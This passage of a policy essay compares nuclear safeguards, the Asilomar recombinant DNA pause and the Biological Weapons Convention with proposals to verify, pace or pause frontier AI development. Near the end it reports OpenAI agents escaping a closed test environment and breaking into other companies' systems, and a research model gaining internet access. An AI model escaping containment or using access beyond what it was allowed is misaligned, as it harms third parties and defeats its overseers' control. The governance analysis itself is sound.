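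Neither government wanted control badly enough to accept those risks. Stalin had committed himself to a Soviet bomb after Hiroshima and opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the project. In Washington, many officials thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe with a shrunken army. They also expected to keep their monopoly for many years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime project, believed the Soviets lacked high-grade uranium and the industry to do without it. Much of the public believed that anyone who learned a single "atomic secret" could build a bomb, and scientists who tried to correct this had little success. Believing they could keep the technology to themselves gave Americans less reason to negotiate over it.

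*Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, presents the episode as a lesson in countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, and describes what they would surrender in arms control as largely symbolic. But in 1946 the Soviets would have surrendered the secrecy that protected their half-built programme from attack, which was a practical loss.

Zaidi and Dafoe can imagine control succeeding only in a very different world, for instance if the two powers had been equally strong, or if Stalin had died in 1945 and had more accommodating successors. They also warn that this is one case, and that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one. Their explanation can still be tested. If it is right, agreement should be easier when inspections expose less and the parties have less to lose, and the next treaty supports this.

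### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1957 governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that countries don't divert it to weapons. It owns no mines or enrichment plants. Most of its work later came from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. There are five: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. They promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries make them. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect all their nuclear material. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear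 technology, and every member agrees to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

The treaty left dangerous plants under national control, the arrangement that Oppenheimer's group had thought unworkable. The strongest countries also avoided the hardest step, because they kept their weapons and did not have to open their military sites. Boudreaux and colleagues, in a study that Hatz reviews, argue that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and saw a shared interest in stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Almost every country has joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel, which all have nuclear weapons, never did.

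### How nuclear inspectors work

Inspections resemble an audit. Each country declares its nuclear material and the sites that hold it. Operators keep accounts, and inspectors compare the accounts with what they can count, weigh and sample. For any site and period, they calculate the "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

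If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg, it should have 110 kg left. If inspectors measure 109 kg, they have to find out whether the missing kilogram is a measurement error, residue in the pipes or theft. Seals show whether anyone has opened containers between visits, and cameras record what happens in storage areas and at reactors.

The agency compares a discrepancy with the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a first bomb, allowing for manufacturing losses. For plutonium it is 8 kg, a little more than the 6 kg or so in the Nagasaki bomb. For highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235), it is the amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235. For less enriched uranium, it is the amount containing 75 kg, because a bomb-maker would have to enrich the material further. Inspectors aim to detect a diversion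 of separated plutonium within about a month, because a prepared country could turn it into a weapon in roughly that time. For low-enriched uranium, they aim to detect a diversion within a year.

Accounting works well for objects that inspectors can count, such as fuel rods, and less well for liquids and powders. A large plant might separate 8 tonnes of plutonium from used fuel in a year. If its operators measure that flow to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Enough plutonium for several bombs could therefore go missing without showing up in the yearly balance, so the agency relies heavily on cameras, frequent stocktaking and continuous monitoring at such plants.

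### South Africa, Iraq and North Korea

South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It made six bombs from highly enriched uranium while it was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the programme in 1993. The decision to disarm came as the Cold War ended and South Africa was abandoning apartheid, and inspectors did not cause it. They made the disarmament believable by going through the enrichment plant's old records to check that the uranium South Africa declared matched what the plant could have produced.

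Iraq was the agency's worst failure. The country had joined the treaty and regularly admitted inspectors to its main nuclear site, at Tuwaitha, while its scientists worked on enrichment in other buildings there and elsewhere. Inspectors checked what Iraq had declared and found no discrepancies. They discovered the extent of the secret programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. In response, the agency drew up a voluntary Additional Protocol in 1997. Countries that sign it disclose more, admit inspectors to undeclared places and let them take swabs that can detect microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium.

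Inspectors caught the violation in North Korea, but governments had to act on it. When inspections began in 1992, the government said that it had separated a tiny amount of plutonium once. Chemical analysis of samples indicated that it had done so several times. The agency asked to see two waste sites, and North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production from 1994, but the deal collapsed, and North Korea withdrew from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

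The overall count is still encouraging. In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the possibility that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four had them then, and nine have them today: the treaty's five recognised powers, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Kennedy was describing what might happen if governments failed to act, so the difference between his figure and today's count does not measure the treaty's effect. Many countries never wanted a bomb, and others relied on American protection. South Korea and Taiwan dropped weapons work largely under American pressure. But inspections made that pressure more effective, because a country that wanted a bomb had to build a second, hidden supply chain or expel the inspectors, and its rivals could notice either move.

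### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were also negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, amid public alarm over radioactive fallout. Seismographs could detect underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year and the United States asked for seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that summer did not cover underground tests.

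As Daley puts it, each number represented a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept. Suppose seismographs recorded 70 ambiguous tremors in a year and five were secret tests. Inspecting three tremors at random would give about a 20 per cent chance of finding at least one test, and inspecting seven would give about a 42 per cent chance. Inspectors would do better by picking the most suspicious tremors, but a government would still have to judge whether a 20 per cent chance was enough to deter cheating, or whether a 42 per cent chance justified four more visits by possible spies.

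The same evidence can therefore satisfy one government and not another. In March 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The United States would not accept the remaining doubt and invaded that month, but the inspectors turned out to be right.

Daley applies this history to a possible agreement between the United States and China under which each would declare in advance any AI training run above a set amount of computation. Laboratories and data centres would keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips. A joint office would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access when the two didn't match. The agreement would need less trust than a cap because it would only reduce the risk of surprise, without limiting what either side could build.

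The same difficulty sank the Baruch Plan. Daley takes the idea from Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), which argues that access good enough to prove compliance usually also exposes weaknesses a rival can exploit. AI could worsen this problem, and make an agreement harder to reach, by improving the analysis of whatever inspectors collect. A log of chip use might show that a training run stayed under the limit, but a more capable model might also infer from it how the developer trains its systems, which is what the developer most wants to hide. The developer would then want to release less data, which would leave more doubt about compliance, and domestic opponents of the agreement could use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks.

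Cryptography could solve part of this problem. Chips could in principle prove that they had done no more than a permitted amount of computation, without revealing what they computed. Someone would still have to confirm that there were no uncertified chips, and Iraq shows the danger of verifying only what a country has declared. Daley also says that verification can't create an interest in restraint. If a lead in AI might become permanent, the leader gains little by warning its rivals.

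### Proposals for an AI counterpart of the IAEA

In 2023 Sam Altman and two OpenAI colleagues wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The body would inspect and test any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power. Other proposals draw on different parts of nuclear history. Hatz describes O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", in which member countries would regulate their own leading AI developers, share the benefits of AI widely and restrict the supply of essential inputs to non-members. This resembles the bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Emery-Xu and colleagues revive the earlier Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control.

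These proposals have the same political problems as the nuclear arrangements they are modeled on. A group of countries that owns the technology and rations it to others invites the same resentment as the nuclear treaty. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers will agree on AI until they share some idea of what a stable balance would look like, as the superpowers eventually did with nuclear weapons.

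AI companies have begun to arrange inspections of their own. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and track how the company divides its computing power. In some ways, they would have closer access than nuclear inspectors get. But they would be there at the company's invitation, whereas a country that expels the IAEA breaks a legal obligation and alarms its neighbours.

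### Chips, uranium and falling thresholds

Nearly all these schemes rely on tracking AI chips, much as the IAEA tracks uranium and plutonium. The comparison is reasonable up to a point, since advanced chips are scarce and the data centres that train leading models are hard to hide. But chips give off no radiation, so inspectors can't use swabs to tell where they have been. Chips are also much more dual-use than weapons-grade uranium, since the same chip can train a dangerous model and answer customers' questions on the same day.

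The most serious difference is that physics fixes the amount of material a bomb needs. Engineers can economise a little, but 8 kg of plutonium has been a sensible alarm level for decades. But the computation needed for a given AI capability keeps falling as developers find better methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that it falls about sixfold a year. The estimate combines many tests of AI models into a single capability scale, so that models can be compared even if they never took the same test.

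A threshold meant to catch the same capability has to fall just as fast, from T today to T/6^n after n years. The last column below converts the threshold into a number of Nvidia H100s, an AI chip introduced in 2022. It assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its peak, and that training lasts 100 days.

| Time | Threshold for the same capability | H100 chips needed |
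|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^26 operations | About 29,000 |
| After one year | 1.7 × 10^25 | About 4,800 |
| After two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | About 800 |

An inspector looking for 29,000 chips is looking for a large data centre, but 800 would fit in part of an ordinary one.

The rate is uncertain. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a forum post from December 2025, argues for a fall of up to sixtyfold a year, which would bring the threshold to 1.7 × 10^24 after one year. A commenter objected that the estimate relies on models whose makers had used a lot of computation to make up for poor methods, so later developers could easily improve on them. The fall might also slow down. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. A method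 that saves a leading developer three-quarters of its computation may save a small group very little.

Recent models suggest that the problem already exists. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published internal data on the company's model training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which he presents as a reply to a similar disclosure by OpenAI. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state AI safety laws, use that number to decide which models count as "frontier". Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding that threshold, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心 in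 *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

Anthropic has asked since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 operations. With sixfold progress a year, a tenfold cut makes up for only about 15 months, so the new number would soon need replacing too. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, said the company's draft bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Sacks also said that the leading models used about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed cutoff, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Kaplan's figures, published four days after those remarks, show that most recent Claude models exceed the cutoff by less than tenfold. The worry about small companies is fair, and the proposal tries to address it by adding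 tests of company size. 新浪科技's *Anthropic 万字长文* (2026) gives these as AI revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion. However, such tests would also miss a small group that trained a dangerous model cheaply.

Part of the disagreement is about what a threshold is for. A threshold meant to cover the most advanced developers can stay high, because they keep using more computation. One meant to prevent catastrophic misuse has to track a fixed level of danger, such as the ability to help design a pathogen, so it must fall as reaching that level takes less computation each year.

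Regulators could measure something other than computation, but the alternatives are less reliable than weighing nuclear material. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first phase of its training. Kaplan objects that this ignores everything a model learns later. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index against o3's 149, so a limit on loss could have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Developers could also make their loss look worse at almost no cost, since customers don't pay for low loss, whereas a country hiding plutonium has to move it somewhere.

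### The case for hardware controls

Some defenders of hardware controls think critics read too much into Kaplan's disclosure. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion, the first writer called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the effect depends on how much computation the dangerous capabilities need. Kaplan's statement covers most Claude models, so the strongest ones may well have used more than 10^26 operations. This is a good reason to keep watching large data centres, where new dangers will probably appear first, but it is less reassuring about the following years, when the same capabilities become cheaper.

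Another response is to count all of a company's computation instead of looking for single large training runs. Kaplan himself calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments as well as the final training run. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job their chips perform and that auditors check the logs. Governments or companies could then limit the share of computation that goes into making models more capable. In one of the paper's examples, that share falls from 66 to 20 per cent.

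*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the speed of software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. With labour unchanged, cutting research compute from 66 to 20 per cent would reduce progress to (20/66)^0.45, or about 58 per cent of its former speed. Such a limit would slow developers without stopping them, and the computation needed for a dangerous capability would keep falling, but more slowly.

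Dean and Larsen's scheme is the closest thing in AI to nuclear accounting, and it has the same weakness as accounting at the plutonium plant, because its margin of error is large enough to hide a dangerous project. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6 per cent with extra safeguards, even against companies trying to cheat. For a company with the equivalent of 500,000 H100 chips, 6 per cent is 30,000 chips, enough for a run of 10^26 operations in 100 days. Auditors would need other evidence to rule out a hidden project of that size, just as the IAEA needs cameras to supplement its accounting.

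In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker concludes that verifying AI agreements could become about as hard as problems nuclear inspectors have already managed, provided that governments prepare. They would need affordable and secure ways to check chips without exposing private data. They would also need to set up an incomplete system early, with legal authority and working precedents, so that they could close its gaps quickly once they had the political will. The IAEA developed this way. It had inspected declared sites for decades before Iraq's deception led to the Additional Protocol.

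Baker's conclusion concerns AI development that relies on thousands of specialised chips. On the sixfold estimate, a capability that takes 29,000 chips today would take fewer than one thousand in about two years, so governments that want to follow this advice may not have the decades that the IAEA had.

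## The recombinant DNA pause and the Asilomar conference

In 1974, biologists started a worldwide voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments with a one-page letter in *Science*. The moratorium lasted about seven months, and people still cite it as the best example of scientists governing their own risky research.

In recombinant DNA research, biologists cut a piece of DNA from one organism and join it to a vector, a small DNA molecule that can copy itself inside a living cell. They then put the combined molecule into a host, usually a bacterium, which copies the foreign genes every time it divides.

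The usual host was *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), a species that lives in the human gut and can swap genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. The inventors feared they might give it genes for a toxin, antibiotic resistance or cancer, and that the altered bacteria would escape and spread.

### From one experiment to a general halt

In 1971, the laboratory of Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz described the plans at a workshop that June, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned Berg to object. Pollack later called the idea a "pre-Hiroshima condition", according to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports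 that Berg put off the next experiments because he could not be certain that his staff were safe.

The worry was reasonable because many molecular biologists had little training in handling germs and transferred cultures by sucking on a pipette with a cotton plug in it. But some evidence was reassuring. Singer (1977) noted in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* that the millions of people who received SV40 through contaminated early polio vaccines in the 1950s had shown no sign of related illness.

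By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had moved genes for resistance to the antibiotic tetracycline into *E. coli*, where the genes worked. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the danger, and the Academy turned to Berg. By then other researchers were planning the kind of tumour-virus experiment he had given up, and he told Time's *Doomsday* that he was "really shocked".

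Berg and a small group met in April 1974 and drafted an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974). It appeared in July with eleven signatures, including those of Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA. The signatories asked scientists everywhere to join them in putting off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.

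Other research in the field could continue, though the signers wanted researchers to think carefully before using other animal DNA. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, to set up a committee to write guidelines, and they proposed an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". Because the signers had so little data, their appeal relied mainly on their reputations and on the fact that they were giving up experiments of their own.

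Many scientists protested, but Berg and Singer (1995) write in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that the moratorium was "universally observed". Both helped run the Asilomar meeting that followed, and nobody inspected any laboratories. Their claim is credible for scientists who published their work, but it can't cover secret laboratories, and the Soviet Union was then building a covert biological weapons programme.

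### Containment in proportion to risk

In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. Some prominent participants dissented loudly, but *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reports agreement that most experiments could go ahead if the containment matched the estimated risk. Rules would be strict at first, and scientists would revise them as they learned more. A few experiments had to wait, such as those with genes for toxins or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

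Participants also realised that they could breed bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. This safeguard would work even if someone forgot to close an airlock.

The guidelines NIH issued on 23 June 1976 combined physical and biological barriers. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, which required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower before leaving. Biological containment began at EK1, which meant using K-12, a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. For EK2, researchers had to weaken the strain until no more than about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. For EK3, they had to confirm that survival rate with tests in animals.

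The required level depended largely on the source of the foreign DNA. Singer's summary gives these rules for "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers insert a random mixture of an organism's DNA fragments:

| Source of the DNA | Containment required |
|---|---|
| Most plants | P2 and EK1 |
| Birds | P3 and EK2 |
| Primates | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |

Primate DNA needed the strictest containment because primate tissue might carry viruses that infect people. Nobody had yet qualified a strain as EK3, so researchers using primate DNA needed a P4 laboratory, and few existed. The rules for bird DNA were less strict. A researcher who purified a single bird fragment to 99 per cent, and had evidence that it contained no harmful genes, could go down one step on either scale, for example from P3 to P2.

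Under the EK2 standard, bacteria that escaped in a small accident were very unlikely to survive. Singer estimated that a typical laboratory accident would release a few hundred or a few thousand bacteria. If 1,000 escape and each has a one in 100 million chance of surviving, the chance that any survives is about one in 100,000. But ten litres of dense culture can hold about 10^13 bacteria, and if someone poured it down a drain, about 100,000 would survive. This helps explain why the guidelines set a limit of ten litres on experiments with DNA known to make harmful products.

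### Relaxing the rules

Donald Fredrickson, who ran NIH at the time, writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months. He regretted that the drafters had not consulted more experts on infection, who knew how unlikely it was that K-12 could cause an epidemic. But the guidelines contained no procedure for changing them, and critics demanded hearings and environmental reviews, so the revised version took effect only in January 1979.

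The chronology in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) shows that NIH then relaxed its rules quickly. In January 1980 it lowered the requirements for many experiments with the K-12 strain, which about 80 per cent of all recombinant DNA studies used, and in July 1981 it exempted K-12 research altogether. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, now proposed making the guidelines voluntary, but NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. By 1995 most of these experiments were unregulated, and good high schools taught some of them.

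Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, counts hundreds of millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health. This is good evidence that the technique was safer than the signers feared, so it can't also show that the pause prevented a disaster. The case does show that a regulator can start with strict rules and remove them as evidence comes in. But nearly everyone who had to follow the rules wanted them gone, so we don't know whether the same scientists would have accepted tighter ones if the evidence had shown hazards.

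### Why scientists complied

Few laboratories could do recombinant DNA work in 1974. Most of the field's leading researchers fit into the chapel at Asilomar, where they reached their agreement, and many knew each other. Szilard's circle in 1939 was also small, but Joliot refused to join its pact, so small numbers alone did not guarantee agreement.

The biologists also had a common funder, NIH, which paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and supported some laboratories in Europe. NIH had no rules to enforce before June 1976, but it awarded grants on the advice of other scientists. A researcher who ignored the letter might soon have needed a favourable review from someone who had complied.

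Biologists also had little to gain from breaking the moratorium, because they get credit for experiments by publishing them, and publication would have revealed the breach. The 1976 guidelines made similar use of publication, recommending that researchers describe their containment procedures in their papers.

The letter asked scientists to give up only two types of experiment, and only until a meeting it proposed for a few months later. Those who complied knew their rivals faced the same delay. They also had a reason to agree at the meeting because, as Berg recalls, they did not want to leave "the rules for conducting the research to be set by others".

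We can't separate these causes with only one case, but the timing is suggestive. Fredrickson writes that by the spring of 1976 the voluntary agreements made at Asilomar were "losing their hold". NIH was still the main funder, and the threat of outside regulation was growing. The main change was that more than a year had passed without official rules, so the promise to wait seems to have depended on a believable end date.

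### Cambridge, Congress and public consent

On the evening NIH announced its guidelines, Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a special hearing on research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. "No one person or group has a monopoly on the interests at stake," he said, according to Issues in Science and Technology. The city set up a review board and threatened to ban the research completely if the board could not agree on rules that satisfied the city council.

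The board met in public twice a week that autumn. Scientists explained their experiments to people with no training in biology, and supporters of competing safety rules debated each other. In February 1977 the council passed an ordinance that went further than NIH's rules by requiring a city biohazards committee and regular inspections. Other university towns, including Ann Arbor and Berkeley, developed their own rules. The National Library of Medicine's account states that none of the federal, state or local proposals of the 1970s became law. That is correct for Congress, but the Cambridge ordinance was a local law.

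Members of Congress introduced twelve bills in 1977 and 1978, some with heavy penalties. Scientific organisations lobbied hard against them, and none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. The guidelines therefore bound only federally funded researchers, although most companies chose to follow them.

Many scientists had feared that public debate would cripple their field. The debate in Cambridge took about eight months and added some inspections, and the city later became a centre of the biotechnology industry. Issues in Science and Technology credits the hearings with building the trust that made this possible and concludes that self-policing by experts is never enough. The effect of that trust is hard to separate from the attraction of two famous universities, but the hearings at least did not drive the industry away.

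Berg gives more of the credit to the scientists, who he thinks won public trust by raising the alarm about their own work and letting journalists report every quarrel. He was less sure in March 1977, when a television interviewer asked whether he regretted speaking out. He said it had been right "in that time and place" but that he didn't know what he would do if he had to decide again, according to the magazine Distillations.

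### Weapons, ethics and money

The organisers of Asilomar kept biological weapons, gene therapy and genetic screening off the agenda, and critics have attacked them for it ever since. Berg and Singer reply that they did so deliberately, because the meeting was short, those applications were speculative, and the participants had to decide within days whether planned experiments could make people ill.

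This is a fair defence for gene therapy, which was many years away, but a weaker one for weapons, because a government that wanted a more dangerous germ could start using the technique at once. In June 1982 NIH's advisory committee considered adding a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons. It decided against the ban, reasoning that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union was secretly violating at the time, already covered such work.

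Asilomar offers limited lessons about catastrophic misuse because the signers wanted to prevent accidents and chose methods suited to that aim. A weakened bacterium protects the public from a careless researcher, but a hostile one can choose a stronger strain. The risk of losing colleagues' respect or the next NIH grant would not deter someone planning an attack.

*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), written around the conference's fiftieth anniversary, reassesses the episode with more attention to money. Yi follows the experiments that Mertz and John Morrow, another of Berg's students, planned, carried out or abandoned, and argues that these experiments aroused both fear and excitement. On this account, the controversies over safety and commercial use had common origins in the laboratory.

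The timing of the pause seems important. In 1974 recombinant DNA had no practical applications. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that inventors could patent genetically engineered organisms, and a moratorium after that would have hurt investors as well as professors. In 2004 Berg doubted that the Asilomar model would work for newer disputes, partly because economic self-interest often complicated them. He also thought Asilomar had worked because scientists settled the matter before a permanent opposition formed.

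### Attempts to pause or slow AI

Virologists later tried the same method with bird flu experiments, and in late 2026 a US agency reportedly asked AI companies to pause some cryptography research. The broader attempts to slow AI development are closer to the 1974 pause.

Vermeer likens the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter to the earlier calls to suspend genetic engineering. The letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Leading researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported it, but Elon Musk was the only head of an AI company who did, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*. Most of the people who would have had to stop had not agreed to, and no leading company stopped. The letter may still have made later proposals more acceptable, but its separate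 influence is hard to establish because ChatGPT was drawing attention to AI at the same time.

By 2026 some of the companies were asking for a slowdown. In June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated agreement to pause or slow the development of the most advanced models (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control*, 2026). On 28 July employees of several developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the list made that day shows 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026), and Willison (2026) reports 1,324 by early August. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki.

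The statement's signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they don't call for a stop or a pause. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, likewise describes the tools as intended for use if a slowdown becomes necessary. Berg's letter similarly asked NIH for a committee, but its signers also gave up their own experiments, which the statement's signers don't do. The number of signatures is a poor guide to how many signers would support a halt that made their employer lose its lead.

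Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes why companies hesitate to slow down. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by competing, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither competed. Biologists faced a mild version of this, since a rival might have made a discovery first. But a company can profit from a secret training run without publishing it, so publication doesn't expose a breach as it would have in 1974.

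OpenAI has nevertheless halted some of its own work. In July 2026 it disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of at least two other companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training. Axios reported that on 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error.

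In a further halt, from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that such training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. These are containment measures, like the biologists' airlocks. They may reduce the chance of another escape, but they don't stop a customer from misusing a finished model. This account comes from OpenAI itself, and the halts did not bind its competitors.

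In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes rules that would bind competitors by law. The rules would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside laboratories and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

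| | Few parties | Common funder or authority | Short | Way to resume | Fear of outside rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists, 1974 | Yes | NIH, for most | Seven months | International meeting | Strong |
| Open letter, 2023 | Yes, but most company heads did not sign | None | Six months or more | No one named to decide | Too weak to bring companies in |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Yes | Seeks government help | No pause requested | Not applicable | Signers want government involved |
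| OpenAI, August and September 2026 | One company | Its own management | About two weeks; 11 days | Set end date in August; new containment after September | Effect unknown |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Leading developers | Government, by law | 60 to 90 days at a time | Tests and assessments | Proposes outside rules |

Amodei's plan comes closest to the conditions of 1974, because a government with power over every leading developer could do what NIH did with grants. But an American law would not automatically bind developers abroad. If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as estimated, it falls by about a third in 90 days, so each wait would make it easier for a developer outside the law to catch up. Nobody has tried such a wait, so it is also unknown whether it would give evaluators enough time to find a dangerous ability.

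The politics have reversed since the 1970s. Biologists accepted restrictions partly to avoid legislation, and then lobbied against bills in Congress. In 2026 the head of a leading AI company asked for a law, and David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would serve the companies it was supposed to restrain, according to a December report by Axios. Developers that want regulation have no reason to pause in order to avoid it, so a government would probably have to enforce a pause that covers them all.

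## The Biological Weapons Convention and the Soviet programme that broke it

Governments outlawed biological weapons in a 1972 treaty. Nearly every country has since joined it, but it still has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped write the treaty and signed it, then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history for about twenty years.

### Why the United States renounced its weapons

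The United States gave up biological weapons before the Biological Weapons Convention existed. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) presents declassified papers on that decision. By 1969 the Vietnam War had drawn public criticism to the country's chemical and biological programmes, and in April the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review because he expected the criticism to grow. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, gave studies to his former colleague Henry Kissinger, by then President Nixon's national security adviser. According to these studies, biological weapons carried high risks and would add little to the American arsenal. A panel of the president's science advisers also recommended giving them up.

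On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced all biological warfare and limited future work to defence. The next day he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that his predecessor, Lyndon Johnson, could not have done this.

Protest seems to have put the question on the agenda, and technical studies helped to answer it. We can't be sure which counted for more with Nixon, since neither he nor Kissinger mentions the decision in his memoirs. But the United States kept its nuclear weapons and gave up biological weapons that its own experts thought it hardly needed, so we can learn little from the episode about whether a government will give up a weapon it values.

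The order also left gaps, because defensive research could include offensive work if designing a defence required it. In 1975 a Senate investigation revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept a small stock of biological agents and toxins in violation of the ban, which showed that even a president couldn't be certain his own officials had obeyed.

### What the convention bans and what it leaves unchecked

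The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons, or pass them to anyone else. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned their use in war.

The convention defines violations largely by purpose. A laboratory may grow a dangerous germ to make a vaccine but not a weapon, and it may keep only as much as the peaceful use justifies. A ban on the germs themselves would have outlawed a good deal of medicine. But because the rule depends on purpose, an outsider's discovery of the germ in a laboratory does not by itself prove a violation.

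The convention also has no body responsible for checking compliance. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, as a permanent member, could veto an investigation of itself. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 had at least given inspectors access to the sites that countries declared.

### A weapons programme under civilian cover

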